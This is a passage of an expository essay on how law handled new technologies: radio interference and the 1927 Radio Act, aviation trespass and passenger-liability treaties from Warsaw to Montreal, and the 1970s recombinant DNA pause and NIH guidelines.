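If two stations within range use the same frequency, the receiver cannot separate them and plays both programmes at once. If the frequencies differ slightly, the two waves drift in and out of step, and the listener hears a whistle whose pitch equals the difference between the two frequencies. Stations at 1,000 and 1,001 kilocycles produce a tone of 1,000 cycles a second, about two octaves above middle C.

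Stephen Davis, the Commerce Department's chief lawyer, worked out in *The Law of Radio Communication* (1927) how many stations could fit on the air. Speech and music spread a station's signal up to 5,000 cycles a second on either side of its main frequency, so each station fills a channel 10 kilocycles wide. The broadcasting band ran from 550 to 1,500 kilocycles, which gave 95 channels, or 89 after allowing for Canada's needs. From 1923 the United States always had more than 500 broadcasting stations. Some could share a channel by using it at different hours or from distant cities, but at night the upper atmosphere reflects these waves and can carry them hundreds of miles, so even distant stations could interfere with each other.

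Two radio stations using the same frequency do the same harm to each other, even if neither is careless. This is a coordination failure, unlike a train wreck caused by a signalman's mistake, where a court can make the careless party pay. Proof of who caused the interference does not settle which station should move to another frequency, so a judge who orders one to move has to choose whose listeners to protect.

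Tort law offered only partial help. Davis considered trespass, but a radio wave does not change the house it passes through, and he thought a court would probably refuse to hear such a case. Nuisance law, which covers barking dogs and factory bells, might help a neighbourhood if a badly shielded machine had destroyed its radio reception. It was less suited to disputes between stations, because listeners hear the interference and the broadcaster does not.

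A few towns tried to legislate against radio interference. In 1923 Atchison, Kansas, made it unlawful "unnecessarily and electrically to disturb the atmosphere" within the city limits (Kirkpatrick, 2011, *Regulation Before Regulation*). The ordinance dealt mainly with local equipment and could not regulate a transmitter in another state.

### The *Titanic* and the first licences

Ships were the first important users of radio, because out of sight of land they had no other way to call for help. In January 1909, another ship tore a hole in the liner *Republic* in fog off Massachusetts. The *Republic* called for help by wireless telegraph, and nearly everyone aboard survived. The Wireless Ship Act of 1910 required ships leaving American ports with 50 or more people aboard, except on short voyages, to carry a skilled operator and a radio with a range of at least 100 miles.

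The *Titanic* sank on 15 April 1912, and about 1,500 people died. The *Carpathia* received its distress calls and rescued some 700 survivors, but the *Californian*, which was much closer, missed them because its only radio operator had gone to bed. In July Congress amended the 1910 Act to require passenger ships to carry two operators and keep a constant watch.

Congress passed the broader Radio Act that August. After the *Titanic* sank, newspapers had printed a false report that the ship was under tow with everyone safe, and many people blamed amateurs for garbling the messages. The disaster helped trigger the Act, but the navy had been complaining about amateurs for years, and Congress was already considering licensing bills. Licences would have done little to help the passengers, who needed someone nearby to be listening to the radio.

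The 1912 Act required anyone transmitting across state lines to have a licence from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor. It reserved wavelengths from 600 to 1,600 metres for the government, gave ships 300 and 600 metres, and left wavelengths below 200 metres to amateurs. It also punished malicious interference. But it did not assign wavelengths to individual stations within each group, because in 1912 there were enough for everyone.

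Congress did not mean the Secretary to choose among applicants. According to Davis, a House committee compared the licences to the papers that the government issued to some 25,000 merchant ships. Soon afterwards the Secretary asked whether he could refuse a licence to a Long Island station that he believed Germans controlled, given that Germany barred similar American-owned companies. The Attorney General said he could not.

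### How the licensing system collapsed

Broadcasting to the public grew quickly after 1920, but the 1912 Act had set aside no wavelengths for it. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, put all the broadcasters on 360 metres and later added 400 metres. By 1923 several hundred stations were trying to share the two wavelengths.

Hoover had meanwhile refused to renew the licence of a telegraph company in New York. In *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co., Inc* (1923), he argued that he could not find a wavelength for the station that would avoid interference. The appeals court in Washington ruled that he had to issue the licence anyway, but that he could choose whichever wavelength he judged would cause the least interference. The company dismantled its station before the Supreme Court could hear Hoover's appeal.

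Hoover made full use of the power the court had left him. In March 1923 he called a conference of radio interests, and on its advice his department began assigning each broadcaster a particular channel. Davis reports little interference on 1 July 1926, when 528 stations were on the air.

By then another court had undermined the arrangement. The department had limited Zenith, a Chicago broadcaster, to certain hours on one night a week. Zenith switched to another wavelength and broadcast at other times, and the government prosecuted it over a transmission on 19 December 1925. Judge Wilkerson ruled in 1926 that Zenith had committed no crime. Davis explains that the judge found the Act ambiguous, and courts read ambiguous criminal statutes in favour of the accused. Wilkerson also suggested that if Congress had meant to let the Secretary add his own restrictions, the Act might be unconstitutional,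 because it gave him no standard to follow.

Wilkerson did not mention the Intercity ruling, which had taken the opposite view of the Secretary's power over wavelengths. Hoover asked the Attorney General for advice, and on 8 July 1926 the Justice Department sided with Wilkerson. It concluded that the Secretary could not assign wavelengths, limit a station's power or hours, or put an expiry date on a licence.

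From then on, each licence recorded the wavelength the applicant chose. Many stations changed wavelength or increased their power, regardless of the effect on neighbouring stations. By 1 January 1927 there were 611 or 671 broadcasting stations (Davis gives both figures). An estimated 20 million Americans listened to the radio, and they complained loudly.

Stations had far outnumbered channels for three years before the breakdown. From July 1926 no official could tell a station to stay on its channel, which made the coordination failure much worse. But the rulings that left officials without this power were interpretations of the 1912 Act, which was itself a specialized regime. Hardly anyone had asked a court to apply general-purpose law, so the confusion of late 1926 is little evidence of whether that law could have controlled the interference.

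### A court protects the first station

The *Chicago Tribune*'s station had broadcast on a wavelength of 302.8 metres since December 1925. In September 1926, a competitor moved to a frequency close enough to interfere with its programmes. In *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station, Inc* (1926), the newspaper asked an Illinois court to keep the competitor off nearby frequencies.

Judge Francis Wilson had no radio precedent to follow, so he used analogies that Davis sets out at length. In the dry western states, whoever first diverted a stream and put the water to use could keep that share against later arrivals. The first trader to use a name or mark on his goods could stop others from copying it. When a new power line caused buzzing on an older telephone line, many courts had made the electricity company adjust its equipment. In each case, the first user gained a right to continue,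 even if he did not own the stream, the word or the street.

In November 1926 Wilson ruled for the *Tribune*. He reasoned that it had spent time and money teaching listeners where to find its station, and that the newcomer would lose much less by moving. He temporarily barred the defendants from causing material interference within 100 miles, and suggested that the stations be at least 50 kilocycles apart. He also held that the 1912 Act did not preempt such lawsuits in state courts.

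This is a very good example of courts fitting old principles to new inventions, as Dickinson said they could. The principle also resolved disputes that negligence could not, since it favours the earlier station when neither is at fault. It was harder to see how it would work for a whole city. If every station needed 50 kilocycles of separation, the broadcasting band had room for about 20 at a time, and the Chicago area had more than 40. Wilson's order was also only temporary, and because it came from a trial court, it did not bind judges in other states.

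### The Radio Act of 1927

President Coolidge signed the Radio Act on 23 February 1927, about three months after Wilson's ruling. The Act ended every existing licence and created a five-member Federal Radio Commission to issue new ones. Each broadcasting licence could last at most three years. Before getting one, a broadcaster had to waive any claim that past use of a frequency gave it a right that could override the government's power to regulate.

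The commission would grant a licence only if the station served the "public convenience, interest, or necessity". Congress did not define the phrase in the Radio Act. States had long used similar words in regulating gas and bus companies, and since 1920 a railway had needed a certificate of public convenience and necessity from the Interstate Commerce Commission before building a new line. Davis expected the radio commission to consider a station's equipment, reach and programmes, and warned that judging programmes came close to censorship.

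An applicant facing refusal could have a hearing and then appeal to a court. The Act did not compensate owners who lost their right to broadcast, although a committee of the American Bar Association had warned in December 1926 that courts might find the lack of compensation unconstitutional. The committee had proposed paying these owners from a tax on the stations that kept their licences.

### Had general law failed?

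In *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959), the economist Ronald Coase challenged what had been the usual account for three decades, that radio had fallen into chaos and only the government could restore order. He argued that lawmakers had misunderstood scarcity. Nearly everything people use is scarce, and prices normally decide who gets it. If one person grew wheat on a piece of land while another parked cars on it, they would interfere with each other too, and the law prevents this by giving somebody the right to exclude others.

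Suppose one station earns $50,000 a year from a frequency and a rival could earn $80,000. If the first station owns the frequency, both gain from a lease at any annual price between those amounts. If the rival could earn only $30,000, the first station keeps the frequency. No official has to compare their programmes in either case. Coase thought the argument for prices was especially strong because the possible uses were so varied. The Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023) quotes a passage that mentions the police, taxis, oil prospectors and film companies.

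The economist Thomas Hazlett agreed with Coase about markets but not about the history. In *The Rationality of U. S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (1990), he argued that Congress understood property rights and rejected them. In his account, Wilson's ruling showed that courts were already creating such rights, and Congress cut the process short because licensing gave politicians influence over broadcasters. The big stations accepted public-interest duties in return for protection from new competitors. A system of first-come ownership would have given them less protection, because newcomers could have claimed unused frequencies.

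Hazlett suspects that Hoover let the chaos happen. Hoover did not appeal the Zenith ruling or try to organize voluntary cooperation, and the confusion put pressure on Congress to give him the law he had wanted for years. The broadcasters' trade association had also asked in 1925 for licences based on "convenience and necessity", with consideration for existing stations.

There is good evidence that Congress knew what it was rejecting. *From Free Privilege to Regulation* (Kruse, 2011) shows that wireless companies had been competing for rights to frequencies since before the First World War. Senator Robert Howell of Nebraska said he wanted to bring any claim of ownership to the surface "now, and not 25 years from now".

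The timing fits less well with the idea that Wilson's ruling provoked the policy, because opposition to private ownership was already well established. The Senate had passed a bill declaring the airwaves the people's "inalienable possession" in April 1924. A resolution requiring licensees to give up claims to wavelengths was before the Senate in July 1926, four months before the ruling, and became law that December. The ruling may still have hurried Congress along.

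*Radio Regulation Revisited* (Moss and Fein, 2003) finds that legislators were instead motivated mainly by the worry that a few owners would control what the public heard. Senator James Couzens of Michigan pressed Davis on whether one company could take over Chicago's airwaves by buying up its stations, since the department routinely transferred a licence to whoever bought the equipment. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas said that if a trust bought every newspaper in the country, people could start new ones, but that they could not start new radio stations because the number was limited.

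Moss and Fein admit that speeches can hide selfish motives, but parts of the Act support their reading. It barred foreigners from holding licences, which left broadcasters with fewer potential buyers. It also restricted joint ownership of radio and wire systems, a provision aimed at the telephone company AT&T.

Fear of concentrated ownership does not by itself explain why Congress rejected property rights, because Congress could have created them and limited how many one company could hold. Moss and Fein concede that the legislators never fully explained why ordinary antitrust law would not be enough. Licensing did not prevent concentration either. The new commission gave 24 "clear-channel" stations a frequency largely to themselves, and 21 of those stations were affiliated with networks.

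Congress repeated the 1927 radio law in full in the Communications Act of 1934, which replaced the Radio Commission with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). In a sequel, *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum in the 1934 Communications Act* (2014), Hazlett treats this as evidence of what Congress had intended. It counts strongly against Coase's theory that Congress made a mistake, since legislators had by then watched the system work for seven years. It is less useful for choosing between Hazlett's account and Moss and Fein's, because legislators with the motives described in either account could have been satisfied with the system.

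### Bargaining among many stations

Property rights in frequencies would have helped only if owners could trade them without difficulty. Two stations can bargain easily, but at the start of 1927 each channel had roughly seven on average, which makes 21 pairs that might interfere with each other, not counting stations on neighbouring channels. A buyer who wanted to clear a frequency across a region would need every owner's agreement, and the last to sell could demand a very high price.

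Rights to transmit were also hard to define. Land has visible boundaries, but these rights must specify frequency, power, place and hours. The strength of a signal at a given farmhouse changes between day and night.

Listeners had no part in these bargains. American broadcasting was free to receive, and listeners had no simple way to pay a station to stay on the air. A station's income therefore depended on what publicity was worth to its owner or advertisers. This mattered most in remote areas. If a new city station drowned out a distant one, farmers might lose their only evening programme, but neither station would bear much of that loss.

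Jackson (2023), in *Dispelling Revisionist Myths Regarding Spectrum Property Rights in the 1920s*, concludes that property rights would have brought more service to cities but substantially less to the countryside, leaving listeners worse off overall. He bases this on how radio waves travelled in the bands then in use and on the limits of the equipment. His conclusion is the most serious objection to Coase's proposal as a policy for 1927, because it does not depend on legislators' motives. But it concerns a market that never existed, and Wilson's approach lasted too briefly to test it.

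Defenders of property rights can reply that something similar had worked before the breakdown. An article published by Clemson University (2017) describes the years before 1927 as a property system with first-come rights, and stations did buy and sell their places on the dial. But it was Hoover who kept newcomers off those places, using powers he turned out not to have. That experience shows that secure rights reduced interference, but not that courts could have kept them secure in several hundred separate disputes.

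### What auctions show

Leo Herzel, a student inspired by a plan for market socialism, proposed selling frequencies in 1951, before Coase did, according to Hazlett's *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum*. For decades the FCC instead held hearings to compare applicants, and later drew lots for some licences. It held its first auction in July 1994.

Auctions became the normal way to award American wireless licences. In *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*, Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2009) estimate by a rule of thumb that auctions had saved the country about $17 billion in economic losses. Auctions also disproved the old assumption that only an official could sensibly choose who got a licence.

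Giving licence holders more freedom may matter more than auctioning the licences. Hazlett, Palida and Weiss (2024), in *Governing complex externalities*, compared American mobile phone systems of 1946 to 1978 with the cellular networks of 1983 to 2015, whose operators had much broader rights over their frequencies. The later networks coordinated far more traffic, but technology also improved enormously over that time, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from the broader rights.

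Mobile phones also avoid much of the bargaining problem of 1927. Their signals travel short distances, and each company runs the towers and network its customers use, so it can settle most conflicts internally. Customers pay the company directly, which gives it a reason to care about their reception.

Even with auctions, radio is still governed by a specialized regime rather than general-purpose law. The FCC decides which frequencies to sell, draws the boundaries of each licence and sets technical limits. An advocate of wider property rights complained in *Free the Spectrum* (The American Interest, 2017) that the government still allocated most useful frequencies much as it had in 1927.

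## Aviation: trespass overhead, damage below and injured passengers

Aviation began with a problem of trespass because the air above a field, unlike the radio frequencies that stations fought over in the 1920s, seemed to have a clear owner. An old maxim gave it to whoever owned the field. Lawmakers also had to decide who should pay when an aircraft fell on a stranger's house, and what an airline owed to injured passengers and the families of the dead. They wrote much of this law early, while courts still had few precedents.

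### Who owns the sky

Under the maxim *cujus est solum, ejus est usque ad coelum*, whoever owns the soil owns everything up to the sky. This rule was useful when a neighbour's roof overhung a boundary. But entering someone's land without permission is a trespass even if it does no harm, and a court can order the trespasser to stop. If landowners owned the sky, a pilot who crossed 300 farms without permission would commit 300 trespasses, and any of the farmers could sue. The rule would have suited aviation very poorly, because trespass law protects people's possession and use of their land, and a plane at 3,000 feet disturbs neither.

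Britain's Parliament dealt with the problem in the Air Navigation Act 1920. Under section 9, landowners could not sue for trespass or nuisance merely because an aircraft had flown over at a reasonable height for the wind and weather. But if an aircraft caused material damage below, its owner had to pay even if nobody proved negligence. According to the High Court's judgment in *Leonard James Glen & Others v Korean Airlines Company Limited* (2003), Winston Churchill, then Secretary of State for Air, told Parliament that the aim was to reconcile landowners' rights with the practical needs of civil aviation. A leading textbook later called section 9 "a compromise or bargain".

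The US Air Commerce Act of 1926 created a public right to fly through "navigable airspace", meaning the air above the minimum safe altitude prescribed by federal officials. By the 1940s the minimum for airliners was 500 feet by day and 1,000 feet at night. The Act did not clearly settle what a pilot could do below the minimum, where every aircraft must fly in order to land.

Landowners near airports soon took that question to court. *The Liability of an Aviator for Damage to Persons and Property* (Hearne, 1931) describes two rulings from 1930. A federal court in Ohio treated flight below 500 feet as a trespass, and a Massachusetts court did the same for flights at 100 feet. Time's *Sky the Limit?* reported that a 500-foot limit could force the average airport to grow by 3,500 feet in each dimension. Approved aircraft had to be able to glide at least seven feet forward for every foot they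 dropped, so a plane that stayed at 500 feet until it crossed the boundary would need that much more room to land. The Massachusetts court still refused to ban the flights, largely because they passed over brush and woods and the occupants had not shown that the planes disturbed them much.

The Ninth Circuit's *Hinman v. Pacific Air Transport* (1936) went much further. The owners of 72½ acres in Burbank, California, complained that two airlines regularly flew less than 100 feet above their property when landing, and as low as five feet in one place. They claimed the air up to at least 150 feet, and sought $90,000 from each airline and an order to stop the flights. The court said that the maxim, read literally, "never was the law", and that landowners owned only as much of the air as they used, for as long as they used it. It added that under the owners' theory a radio operator would be a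 trespasser too. A low flight could still be unlawful if it interfered with someone's use of the land, but these owners lost because they had not described any actual harm.

Thomas and Tinie Causby raised chickens on 2.8 acres near an airport at Greensboro, North Carolina. The armed forces began using the airport in May 1942, and bombers on the approved landing path crossed the property at 83 feet, 18 feet above the tallest tree. The noise and glare kept the family awake, and about 150 chickens died when they flew into walls in fright. The Causbys gave up the business and sued the government under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids it to take private property without compensation.

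In *United States v. Causby* (1946), Justice Douglas wrote for the US Supreme Court that the maxim that land ownership extends upward without limit "has no place in the modern world", because otherwise every transcontinental flight would expose its operator to countless lawsuits. But the majority also ruled for the landowners, the Causbys. It reasoned that landowners must control the air just above the ground to build or plant trees, and that flights so low and frequent that they directly interfered with the use of the land took part of the owner's property. The Court sent the case back because the lower court, which had put the loss at $2,000, had not said exactly what right the government had acquired or for how long.

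Justice Black, dissenting, thought the noise and glare amounted at most to a tort. He worried that a constitutional ruling would prevent Congress from adjusting landowners' rights as air travel grew.

Courts could probably have allowed high-altitude flight without a statute. The *Hinman* judges relied on ordinary property principles, and Hearne mentions a lower court in Pennsylvania that in 1922 refused to treat a flight as low as 50 feet over posted land as illegal entry. But most of the important rulings came after Congress had declared a public right to fly, and Douglas relied on that declaration. In Britain, the poor fit between existing law and flying remained largely a prediction, because Parliament acted when civil flying had barely begun.

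Relying on courts would also have been risky. The *Hinman* judges doubted that a state legislature could abolish landowners' rights to the sky if those rights were real, because the Constitution protects property. One early ruling in favour of the maxim might therefore have been very hard to undo. A fixed minimum of 500 feet is also easier for pilots to follow, because they can check it on an altimeter but cannot tell from the cockpit how much air each farmer below is using.

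Statutes also had problems. West Virginia set a minimum flying altitude of 2,500 feet over towns while the federal minimum was 1,000, and Hearne could say only that he believed the federal rule should prevail. Near the runway, where people were most likely to suffer from aircraft, judges still had to decide how low aircraft could fly.

### When an aircraft falls on a house

In the leading American case on damage on the ground, *Guille v. Swan* (1822), a balloonist came down in a private garden in New York and a crowd rushed in after him. The court held him liable for all the damage, including what the crowd had done. Binzer (1945), in *Civil Aviation*, traces the practice of holding fliers liable without proof of fault to this case. Hearne thought the case was no guide for aeroplanes, because pilots, unlike balloonists, can steer.

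In 1911 Connecticut passed the first American statute on aeroplanes, which made fliers responsible for all the damage they caused. Massachusetts adopted a milder rule in 1913, under which courts would presume that the flier had been negligent, but dropped it six years later. In 1922 the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, a body that drafts statutes for states to adopt, proposed a Uniform State Law for Aeronautics. The proposed law made an aircraft's owner strictly liable for injuries to people and property below, unless the victim's own negligence had contributed. A pilot who did not own the aircraft was liable only if negligent.

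One argument for strict liability was that people on the ground had not agreed to the risk and could do nothing to avoid it. Another was that a crash often destroyed the aircraft and killed the witnesses, so a homeowner might never find out whether anyone had been careless. John Wigmore, a prominent scholar of evidence law, estimated that a victim could have proved the cause in fewer than one in five early accidents. According to a later estimate, about a third of claimants could establish liability for fatal accidents in 1939.

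Official investigators seemed to do better. Hearne cites Commerce Department figures for 1928 showing that only about 8% of civil aviation accidents had an undetermined cause. But finding that an engine failed does not prove that anybody was negligent, so these figures don't contradict Wigmore's as much as they appear to. On either set of figures, a negligence rule could leave a liability gap.

Three airliners crashed at Elizabeth, New Jersey, in less than two months in the winter of 1951–52, and people on the ground sued under the state's version of the uniform law. The airlines argued that liability without fault was unconstitutional. In *Prentiss v. Nat'l Airlines, Inc.* (1953), a federal district court disagreed. Judge Hartshorne reasoned that it was fair to make an industry bear the cost of its own dangers, as employers already bore the cost of workers' injuries. When the airlines pointed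 out that cars had killed many more people in the area, he answered that there were vastly more cars, and that the results would be staggering if aircraft were as common.

By then many states were moving back to negligence. Twenty-three had adopted the uniform law, although some, including Wyoming, Missouri and Montana, left out the clause on ground damage. Idaho switched to ordinary tort rules in 1931. The commissioners withdrew the uniform law in 1943, and by 1945 only 18 states still had its rule on owners' liability. Six had it in 1987: Delaware, Hawaii, Minnesota, New Jersey, South Carolina and Vermont.

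Some of the objections had been raised from the start. Hearne complained that an owner would have to pay even if a thief was flying the plane, or if another pilot's recklessness had forced it down. He wanted liability to depend on why the aircraft came down. He thought a pilot whom someone else had wrongfully forced down should owe nothing, but one who chose to land on a farmer's property in a sudden storm should pay for the damage. He compared the second pilot to a captain who ties his ship to somebody's wharf to save it from a storm, in which case the shipowner has to pay for the broken wharf.

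The change came mainly because flying had become safer and more familiar. In December 1984 a plane ran out of fuel and came down on the roof of Douglas Crosby's garage in Seattle, causing $3,199.89 in damage. In 1987 Justice Callow, writing for a majority of Washington's Supreme Court, held that Crosby had to prove negligence. Flying was by then ordinary and safer than driving, and federal rules covered the design, testing and maintenance of aircraft. Passengers had to prove negligence, so he saw no reason to treat people on the ground differently. A judge could also let a jury infer negligence from the crash itself.

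Dissenting in *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft Company*, Justice Brachtenbach pointed out that the same court had held a wine seller strictly liable when a glass shattered in a customer's hand. The majority's ruling gave a man whose house had been hit by a plane a harder case to prove than that customer had.

Brachtenbach had the better argument about fairness. The safety of flying is no reason to make a homeowner pay for a crash that nobody can explain. Because flying is safe, few homeowners will ever need strict liability, so it would have cost the airlines little. Callow's argument about safety depended heavily on federal regulation, so American states were returning to negligence for ground damage while a specialized regime controlled how people built and flew aircraft.

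Britain re-enacted its 1920 rule in 1982. In December 1999 a Korean Air cargo plane crashed in Hatfield Forest two minutes after taking off from Stansted. Neighbours who had seen or heard the crash said it had caused them psychiatric injury. The airline argued that section 9 had been a fixed bargain between landowners and airlines, and that the bargain could not have included such claims in 1920. The High Court decided in 2003 that the strict rule covered psychiatric injury.

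### The Warsaw bargain

Unlike people on the ground, passengers had contracts with the airline, but the effect of those contracts varied by country. According to Binzer, an American airline that served the general public could not use its tickets to avoid liability for negligence. As late as 1942, Canada's Supreme Court let an airline escape all liability because its passengers had signed conditions excluding it. On an international flight, a family's compensation could therefore depend on which country's law a court applied.

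Fault was also hard to prove. American courts sometimes used a rule called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a court infer negligence from an accident that would not normally happen without it. Binzer found that courts had applied the rule to a plane that fell from about 200 feet shortly after take-off, but had refused to apply it to engine failures within seconds of take-off or to an unexplained crash with no survivors. These rulings came close to conflicting, which would be a failure signal, but the facts were not identical.

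Airlines feared that a single disaster could bankrupt them, because the possible loss was hard to pay or insure. In 1929 about 45 passengers died for every 100 million passenger-miles flown, so a 1,000-mile trip carried roughly a 1 in 2,200 chance of death. Governments wanted airlines to grow. *The Time Has Come* (2023), published by a law firm that represents crash victims, quotes the US Supreme Court's explanation that airlines needed limited liability to attract investors.

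France called an international conference on private aviation law in Paris in 1925, and a committee of legal experts then spent several years drafting a treaty. Delegates adopted it in Warsaw in October 1929. An American court later said the treaty had two purposes, to make the rules more uniform and to help a young industry raise capital (*In Re Korean Air Lines Disaster of September 1, 1983*).

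Under the Warsaw Convention, an injured passenger did not have to prove negligence. The airline had to pay unless it proved that it had taken all necessary measures to avoid the harm, or that taking them had been impossible. In return, the treaty limited the airline's liability to 125,000 gold francs per passenger, worth about $8,300 when the United States joined in 1934. The limit did not apply if the airline committed wilful misconduct or failed to deliver a ticket. An airline could also agree to a higher limit with its passengers. The US Senate approved the treaty by a voice vote, without hearings or debate.

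A similar treaty on ground damage, adopted in Rome in 1933, attracted far less support. Binzer counted five signatories. Most victims on the ground were in their own country, whose law already applied to them, so governments may have felt less need for an international rule.

### Raising the limit

The limit stayed the same for a quarter of a century while prices and incomes rose. In 1955 the Hague Protocol doubled it to 250,000 gold francs, or about $16,600. The United States refused to ratify the protocol because it considered the increase too small, so the old limit continued to apply to many American passengers.

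On 15 November 1965, the US government gave six months' notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention. It offered to stay if airlines accepted a liability limit of $75,000 per passenger while governments worked towards one of about $100,000. The airlines agreed shortly before the deadline. The Montreal Agreement of 1966 was a private contract among airlines flying to, from or through the United States. It set the limit at $75,000 including legal fees, or $58,000 plus fees where courts awarded fees separately. The airlines also gave up the defence that they had taken proper care, which made them strictly liable for passengers' injuries up to the limit.

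Some families still looked for technical ways around the limit. In September 1983, Korean Air Lines Flight 007 strayed into Soviet airspace and a military aircraft shot it down, killing everyone aboard. The families argued that the airline had lost the protection of the limit because its tickets explained the limit in eight-point type, while the Montreal Agreement required ten-point. The US government was not a party to the case, but the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae supporting Petitioners* (1987) supported the families. The Supreme Court ruled for the airline in 1989.

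The Montreal Convention of 1999 replaced the single limit with two tiers. In the lower tier, an airline must pay compensation even if it was not at fault when a passenger is killed or injured in an accident on board, or while boarding or leaving the plane. The upper tier has no maximum, but the airline can avoid paying it by proving that it was not negligent, as the law firm Deneys explains, or that someone else was entirely to blame. In both tiers, a passenger's own negligence can reduce the award.

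The treaty sets the boundary between the tiers in special drawing rights (SDRs), a unit that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) bases on several major currencies. It was originally 100,000 SDRs, but the treaty provides for regular reviews to keep up with inflation. The boundary has been 151,880 SDRs since 28 December 2024, according to *2024 Revised Limits of Liability Under the Montreal Convention 1999* (2024) from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency. That is about $203,000 at the rate for 3 December in the IMF's *Currency units per SDR for December 2026* (2026).

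Suppose a passenger suffers an injury in a crash and proves a loss of $100,000. The airline has committed no wilful misconduct and cannot show that it took all necessary measures. With gold francs converted at the official price between 1934 and 1971, the passenger would recover these amounts:

| Rules | Limit per passenger | Recovery on a $100,000 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw Convention, 1929 | about $8,300 | $8,300 |
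| Hague Protocol, 1955 | about $16,600 | $16,600 |
| Montreal Agreement, 1966 | $75,000 including legal fees, or $58,000 plus fees | $75,000, out of which the passenger pays a lawyer, or $58,000 plus fees |
| Montreal Convention, 1999, at the 2026 boundary | none | $100,000 |

If the airline proved that it had taken all necessary measures, the passenger would get nothing under the first two sets of rules and the same amounts as before under the last two. A passenger with a $500,000 loss would be sure of about $203,000 under the Montreal Convention, and would get the other $297,000 unless the airline proved it had not been negligent.

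### Did passengers subsidize the airlines?

Critics have long said that the Warsaw limit helped airlines at their passengers' expense. The law review article *The Warsaw Convention* describes it as a somewhat artificial way of insulating airlines, justified by the needs of an infant industry. The drafters' interest in attracting capital is good evidence for this view. The limit moves any loss above it from the airline's investors to the passenger or the passenger's family. It also weakens the airline's financial reason to take care, much as a lack of assets does in Shavell's model.

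But passengers with smaller losses may have been better off under the treaty. If passengers could prove fault only one time in five, the upper end of Wigmore's estimate, a negligence claim for $20,000 was worth $4,000 on average, less than half the Warsaw limit of $8,300. A claim for $100,000 was worth $20,000 on average, well over twice the limit, so passengers with large losses gave up the most. The break-even point was a loss of $41,500. This comparison favors the treaty, because it assumes that the airline never managed to prove it had taken care.

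A limit of $8,300 for a death was also not extraordinary in the 1930s and 1940s. Binzer counted 18 American states and territories that capped damages for wrongful death, most of them at $10,000, and 34 that had no cap.

The case for a subsidy was much weaker by the 1960s, when airlines were an established industry. American domestic flights, which the Warsaw limit did not cover, offer a rough comparison. Kennelly (1975), in *Aviation Law*, called the difference absurd, noting that the family of a passenger killed on a domestic trip might have received only $75,000 if the ticket had continued to London. Domestic airlines grew without the treaty's protection, but the government was supporting them through airmail, so their growth does not prove that the limit was useless in 1929. Still, it is hard to see why airlines that could bear unlimited claims on flights between New York and Los Angeles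 needed a limit of $8,300 on flights to London in 1965.

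## Biotechnology: rules made before any known accident

Genetic engineering had no known victims when biologists halted some of their own experiments in 1974, or when the US government issued its first safety rules for the work in 1976. By contrast, governments wrote the main aviation laws after aircraft had already killed people.

To make recombinant DNA, a biologist cuts a piece of DNA out of one organism and joins it to DNA from another, often a small ring that bacteria carry. A bacterium that takes up the ring copies it whenever the cell divides, and may make the protein the new gene codes for, such as human insulin.

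### The pause and the Asilomar conference

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Other biologists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and settled in people, and Berg postponed the experiment. Within two years the technique had become easy enough for many laboratories to use.

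In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, writing as a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally have. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that bacteria would copy. The request had no legal force, but nobody is known to have ignored it.

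Tort law would have done little about the feared danger, because a cancer caused by an altered gut bacterium would have been very hard to trace to a laboratory decades later. The laboratory also could not judge how much precaution was reasonable when it could not estimate the risk. This was a harder problem than hidden risk in the strict sense, because in 1974 nobody knew how dangerous recombinant DNA was, whereas the American railways had at least known about their own rebates.

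About 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. Lawyers at the meeting reminded them that ordinary liability already applied to their laboratories. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most of the work should go ahead behind suitable barriers. They advised caution because little was known about how well laboratory bacteria survive outdoors, and the molecular biologists who made the new organisms did not usually do the experiments needed to find out.

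Their main principle was that containment should match the estimated risk, starting strict and changing as evidence came in. They described four levels, each of which added to the precautions of the one before:

| Level | Typical experiment | Main precautions added |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
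| Low | New combinations unlikely to make an organism more dangerous | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes fine sprays |
| Moderate | Random pieces of DNA from mammals | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Work that could produce a severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

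Berg and colleagues proposed postponing some experiments even in laboratories with the best equipment. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product. They asked scientists to follow the proposals voluntarily until their countries had their own codes.

The people who wrote the rules wanted to get back to work, which is reason for some suspicion. They also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. But they proposed stricter rules than the law then required.

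### The NIH guidelines

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, issued guidelines on 23 June 1976. The guidelines set four laboratory safety levels, P1 to P4, much like those in the table, and graded weakened strains of *E. coli* from EK1 to EK3. In an EK2 strain, no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. An EK3 strain had to pass further tests in living animals. A researcher copying random pieces of monkey DNA could use an EK2 strain in a P4 laboratory or an EK3 strain in a P3 laboratory, so a weaker bacterium could partly make up for a less secure laboratory.

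The EK2 standard also helps explain the concern about large cultures. Ten litres of densely grown bacteria contain roughly 10 trillion cells. If someone spilled all of it and one cell in 100 million survived, about 100,000 cells would remain alive.

The guidelines applied only to research at institutions that took NIH money for such work, and the main penalty was losing that money. A university accepted them as conditions of a grant, much as it would accept the terms of a contract. Other federal agencies soon imposed them on the researchers they funded. Private companies did not have to follow them, but many promised to, as AI companies have since promised to follow their own safety policies.

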